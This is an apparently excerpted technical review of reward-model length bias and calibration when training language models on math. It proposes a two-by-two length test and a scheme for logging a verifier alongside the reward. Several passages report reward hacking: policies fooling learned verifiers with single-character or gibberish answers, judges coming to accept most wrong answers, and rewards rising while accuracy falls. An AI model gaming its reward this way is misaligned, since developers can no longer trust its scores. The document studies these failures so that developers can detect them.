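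Reber and colleagues tested this using whether a movie review starts with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected the typos whenever it rewrote a review. One such review scored −7.6 in the original, −5.6 after a rewrite that removed the opening vowel, and −5.6 after a second rewrite that restored it. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would make it seem that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

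In another check, the researchers used a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Its score should depend on whether a review is positive, not on its length. As they selected data in which a larger share of the long reviews was positive, the raw difference in score between long and short reviews grew. The estimate of length's effect from a single rewrite stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, while the estimate from two rewrites remained steady near zero.

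With real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than the plain comparison. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of plain comparisons. They print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from Reddit, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. When the original is compared with its rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer version scores higher in only five, by an average of 0.002.

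Eight answers are too few to prove much, but in one case most of the score gain remained after the longer text was shortened. The original answer, which was short and had careless capitalisation, scored 0.117. The long rewrite scored 0.155, and the version shortened again scored 0.147. This suggests that most of the gain came from tidier writing or added content rather than length.

The conclusion about length bias is too broad, though. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also compared two rewrites, and its reward models still scored the longer one higher in about 60% of pairs. The second rewrite in *RATE* may also fail to undo the first. In another printed example, the original only lists the advantages of solid-state drives, while the twice-rewritten version still explains them. If the two rewrites differ less in length than intended, the estimate will be too small. Dividing the change in score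 by the measured change in length would correct for this.

The method assumes that a rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction and that they add the same amount to the score whatever the length. Both assumptions are doubtful for math. Lengthening a solution can introduce a false step, whereas shortening it can delete the working that a reward model needs in order to identify a correct answer. Because these side effects differ, they don't cancel. Reber and colleagues measured the effect of length on movie reviews and ELI5 answers, where these differences matter less.

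### A two-by-two test

A test for math needs four versions of each problem's solution: short and correct, long and correct, short and wrong, and long and wrong. The GSM8K test by Fein and colleagues lacked a long wrong version, and RM-Bench compares original text with rewrites. The following procedure avoids both gaps:

1. Choose problems that the policy solves some of the time, and take one correct and one wrong solution to each.
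2. Have a language model lengthen both solutions and then shorten the long versions. For half of the problems, reverse the order.
3. Discard the originals, so that every comparison is between two rewrites.
4. Run the verifier on all four versions and drop the problem if any answer has changed. Check a sample by hand for new mistakes in the working.
5. Match the two short versions in length, and the two long ones, to within about 10%.

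For the pen problem, with 1 point for correctness and 3 for a fully worked layout, the scores would be:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ($27) | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong ($25) | 0 | 3 |

Length adds 3 points in both rows, for the correct solution and the wrong one, so the reward model has a length bias. If length added points only to the correct solution, the reward model would be responding to good working.

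The main result is the accuracy gap: how often the long correct solution beats the short wrong one, minus how often the short correct solution beats the long wrong one. Each problem supplies one comparison of each kind, so Miller's formula for paired differences applies. To detect a true gap g with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, the number of problems must be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − g²) / g²,

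where q is the share of problems on which the model is right in one comparison and wrong in the other. If q is 20%, a gap of 5 points needs

n = 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 620 problems,

or 1,240 pairs. If q is 40%, the number doubles to about 1,250 problems. A pilot with 100 problems would give a rough value for q. Using different problems for the two comparisons would be less efficient. With accuracies of 80% and 75%, it would take about 1,090 problems for each, by the kind of two-proportion calculation that *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, provides. Extra rewrites of the same problem reduce noise but don't count as new problems.

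With 620 problems and q at 20%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the measured gap. Its position decides the result:

| 95% interval for the gap | Result |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 0 | Length bias |
| Entirely below 0 | Overcorrection |
| Includes 0 and stays within 5 points of it | Neither, or too small to matter |
| Includes 0 and extends more than 5 points from it | Too few problems to decide |

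Equal-length pairs serve the same purpose as the Normal comparisons in RM-Bench. If the model ranks the wrong solution higher in 29% of pairs when the correct one is shorter, and in 21% when the lengths match, even a perfect correction for length would lower the 29% error rate by only 8 percentage points.

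## Does a reward that is calibrated before training stay calibrated during it?

Calibration can fail once training starts, even if the reward model never changes. The policy starts writing responses unlike those used to fit the reward model, and training favours responses that score higher than they should. In some experiments the reward stayed roughly accurate until training ended, while in others the policy was getting undeservedly high scores within a few dozen steps. Tests on a fixed set of responses haven't reliably predicted which would happen, so developers need to compare the reward with verified results during training.

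### How training can break calibration

Suppose a reward assigns every response either a 0.9 or a 0.1 probability of being correct. A policy trains on two problems, one easy and one hard, and attempts both equally often.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Responses scored 0.9 before training | 90% | 10% |
| Correct among those scored 0.9 | 98% | 18% |
| Correct among those scored 0.1 | 55% | 5% |

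Nine in ten of the responses scored 0.9 come from the easy problem, so 90% of them are correct overall. Of those scored 0.1, 10% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0, and average reward and accuracy are both 50%.

Training then teaches the policy to write only responses that score 0.9. Half of these now come from the hard problem, so their accuracy is (98% + 18%) / 2 = 58%, and the ECE is 0.32. On each problem, a response scored 0.9 is still as likely to be correct as before, but the reward was calibrated only for the original mix of responses, and training changed that mix. The policy's accuracy rose from 50% to 58%, while its average reward rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

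Real training can also lower accuracy within a single problem, because the policy learns general habits and may start producing kinds of response it almost never produced before. A kind that makes up one in 10,000 responses would probably be missing from a calibration set of 1,000.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this problem for reward models trained on preferences. A network can't represent human preferences exactly, so fitting it to the starting policy's responses gives the best approximation for those responses, but generally not for a later policy's. Collecting more response pairs from the starting policy doesn't remove this error.

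Their correction retrains the reward model on the original pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy is likely to write. If that policy is ten times as likely as the starting one to write each response in a pair, the pair counts 100 times as much. The method needs no new labels, and it outperformed standard training on summarisation and chatbot tasks. It can't do much about responses missing from the original data. On a verifiable task, labelling fresh responses with the verifier is a more direct solution.

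Calibration errors matter most when they raise the rewards of wrong responses relative to those of correct responses to the same problem. Shum and colleagues show that the error multiplies the policy's gradient, which can make training less stable. If a policy solves 60% of its problems, a reward of 0.6 for every response is perfectly calibrated but gives the policy nothing to learn from, so their claim that a calibrated reward introduces no systematic bias is too strong. Conversely, an overestimate of 0.1 for every response to a problem cancels out in GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of each group.

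### Running a verifier alongside the reward

On problems with known answers, a developer can watch for these errors as they appear:

1. Train the policy on the learned reward alone.
2. Run the verifier on the same responses with a weight of zero, so that its results enter the log but not the reward.
3. Plot the average reward and the verified accuracy against the training step.
4. Regularly measure accuracy on problems that are not used for training.

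A developer with a verifier for every problem could train on the verifier instead of a learned reward. The parallel log is useful for testing a learned reward on math before relying on it for questions without reference answers.

The warning sign is a reward that rises while accuracy stays flat or falls. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, citing sources, following a format and being correct. Its training score reached about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *Reward Under Attack*, the score from one process reward model rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, although accuracy never exceeded 4%.

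Small gaps between the curves can be noise. With 256 responses per step and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is at least 3 percentage points, and more if several responses answer the same problem. Averaging over ten steps makes the curves easier to read.

### Verifiers that the policy learned to fool

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) plotted such curves for verifiers that see the reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math with GRPO. A rule-based checker examined each answer first, and in most runs a language model then reviewed the rejected answers to recover correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o compared 1,000 new responses with the reference answers. The researchers call its verdicts the oracle reward. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators, but it is not a perfect standard.

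R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is a verifier fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of checking answers. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognised among those the rules had missed from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training iterations, the reward it gave surged, while the oracle reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both. A preference for length can't explain both tricks, since one is extremely short and the other is long.

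The table compares this verifier with rules alone and with general-verifier, a fine-tuned model from other researchers. The first two rows give average accuracy on six math test sets, and the third gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training data | Before training | Rules only | Rules and general-verifier | Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
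| DeepScaleR (math) | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 (math) | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

On DeepScaleR, the same small model without fine-tuning reached 57.3%, so fine-tuning made it a worse reward even though the fine-tuned model checked answers better on the fixed test set. Accuracy with the exploited verifier was 3.2 points lower on Skywork-OR1 and 5.5 points lower on the science questions than with rules alone. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate the damage. On DeepScaleR, accuracy collapsed later in training.

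A known weakness isn't always exploited. When Huang and colleagues presented empty symbols as answers, the model without fine-tuning accepted 23.6% of them and the fine-tuned one 29.5%, yet only the fine-tuned one failed in training. They suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the model without fine-tuning, so a stronger policy might succeed.

They also trained with xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. It accepted only 0.2% of the empty symbols, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward during training. They recommend verifiers of this kind. That may be good advice, but xVerify also differed in size and training data, and they trained with it only on DeepScaleR.

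### Judges calibrated on the policy's own responses

A judge without the reference answer has a harder task. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked language models whether the final answer to a GSM8K problem was correct, and used the difference between their scores for "Yes" and "No" as the reward. Before training, he fitted Platt scaling, which uses two parameters to turn scores into probabilities, on responses from the two policies he was about to train, and then kept the fit fixed. If calibrating on the policy to be trained were enough, these judges should have worked.

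The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang counted an answer as accepted if it scored above a threshold that 80% of the correct answers had passed before training. The table shows five of his twelve combinations of judge and policy. Accuracy was measured on 200 held-out problems.

| Judge | Policy | AUROC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Accuracy before training | Accuracy at step 150 |
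|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |

In all twelve combinations, the judges ended up accepting between 47% and 99% of the wrong answers, and held-out accuracy did not clearly improve. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the training method could work. The smaller policy gained little even with that reward, so its lack of clear improvement under the judges is weaker evidence against them.

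Judges that separated right from wrong answers better before training tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUROC and the final level of fooling. However, the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had almost the same AUROC with the smaller policy, but the Qwen judge was fooled more.

Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judge were ordinary solutions with a mistake. One correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge gave it a probability of 0.82. Length doesn't seem to have been the main reason these answers worked either. In the one combination for which Wang reports lengths, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the others 183.

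The experiment also shows that accuracy on the training samples can overstate how much the policy has learned. This accuracy rose early in eleven of the twelve combinations. But during training the policy chooses each word at random according to its own probabilities, so its accuracy can rise just because it chooses likely words more often. Wang found that in the four cases he checked, the policy had mostly become more consistent at giving the answers that were already most likely. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on random samples rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but its accuracy when always choosing the most likely word rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the noise. Training curves should therefore be reported with a held-out test in which the policy always chooses the most likely word.

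### A calibrated judge that matched the answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, had much better results with a larger judge. Their company, FuturixAI, built it from Qwen3.8-27B by adding an output layer trained to choose between stated options. The judge reads a problem and a response, but not the reference answer, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They average this probability over both orders of the two options because language models often favour one position.

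They fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled responses to MATH problems, written by four other language models and 36% correct. The fit mainly lowered the judge's probabilities, turning a raw 0.5 into 0.36. They then kept the judge unchanged while training Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 MATH problems for 100 steps. They did four runs that differed only in the reward, and logged the verifier's result for every response.

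| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average tokens on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 863 |
| Same base model, next-token probabilities | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 856 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 1,049 |

The random reward gave each response 0 or 1 by coin toss. It raised MATH500 accuracy by 0.65 points, which is within the noise, so the 4.65-point gain with the judge must come from information in the judge's scores. This control matters because Qwen models sometimes improve at math even with uninformative rewards. But the control doesn't show that the useful information was about correctness, since rewarding format alone also produced large gains in the experiments by Xin and colleagues.

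The answer-key run shows how much the same training achieves with verified rewards. The two runs differed by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better for the judge. Responses grew about a quarter longer with either reward, so the growth isn't evidence that the policy was exploiting the judge. However, each reward had only one training run, and the interval doesn't include the variation between runs.

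The judge stayed largely calibrated during training, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 over the 25,600 responses written in that period. For comparison, the researchers read the probabilities of the two option letters directly from the softmax output of the original Qwen3.8-27B, using the same prompt and fitting data, and these probabilities had an ECE of 0.141. The average reward from the calibrated judge stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, with no sign of the widening gap that exploitation would produce.

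Better calibration didn't clearly produce a better policy. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges on MATH500 could be due to chance. In 57% of the groups, all eight responses were right or all were wrong, so being better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones made no difference there. Both judges also separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.943.

That ability may explain why this judge held up when Wang's did not. It was also about 15 times as large as the policy, but one of Wang's judges had a similar size advantage and its policy still learned to fool it. The training differed too. Agnihotri and Kapoor included a small KL penalty and did not divide by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by it can magnify small errors in the reward. No experiment has separated these explanations.

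### Overconfidence on hard problems

In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave responses an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Its ECE of 0.11 equals the difference between these averages, as expected if the judge was overconfident at nearly every level of confidence.

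The choice of problems explains this better than exploitation does. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout training. The fitting data contained 36% correct responses, and a fitted probability depends on that share. If nothing but the share changed, the log-odds of every prediction should fall by

ln(0.36 / 0.64) − ln(0.17 / 0.83) ≈ 1.0,

which turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.27. The same reasoning may explain why the judge was slightly too cautious on the full training set, where the policy probably solved well over 36% of the problems.

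In this experiment, the reward also gave partial credit for the steps before the first suspected error. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key. The gap is within the noise, but accuracy on the training problems was lower too. Overconfidence may have contributed, although a uniform shift in the probabilities does little harm in GRPO. The judge also gave only 65% of the correct answers a probability above 0.5, which was a more direct problem.

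The study does not split the judge's errors by response length. It reports a correlation of −0.48 between length and reward among wrong answers in the run on hard problems, which is evidence against a strong preference for long wrong solutions. But differences in problem difficulty could produce the same correlation, and because it covers only wrong answers, it can't show whether the judge underrates long correct ones. The judge could have an overall ECE of 0.074 and still make larger errors in opposite directions on long and short responses.

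### When the curves separate

Refitting the two Platt parameters can correct overconfidence like that on the hard problems, and Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest using about 100 newly labelled answers. On code, refitting with 100 labels lowered the judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. But refitting doesn't change which of two responses to a problem scores higher, so it wouldn't have stopped Wang's policies from exploiting their judges' errors.

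Those cases need information that the judge lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training in which the reward comes from a language model's answers to questions about each response. Accuracy improved for a long time, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluating model the reference answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the drop. Stopping training when held-out accuracy peaks also avoids the drop, but does not fix the weakness in the reward.

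If the log shows that accuracy at the same stated probability falls during training for long responses but not for short ones, the policy is probably producing long wrong solutions that the reward overrates. Repeating the two-by-two test on responses from a checkpoint where accuracy has fallen would show whether their length or something else raises the score.
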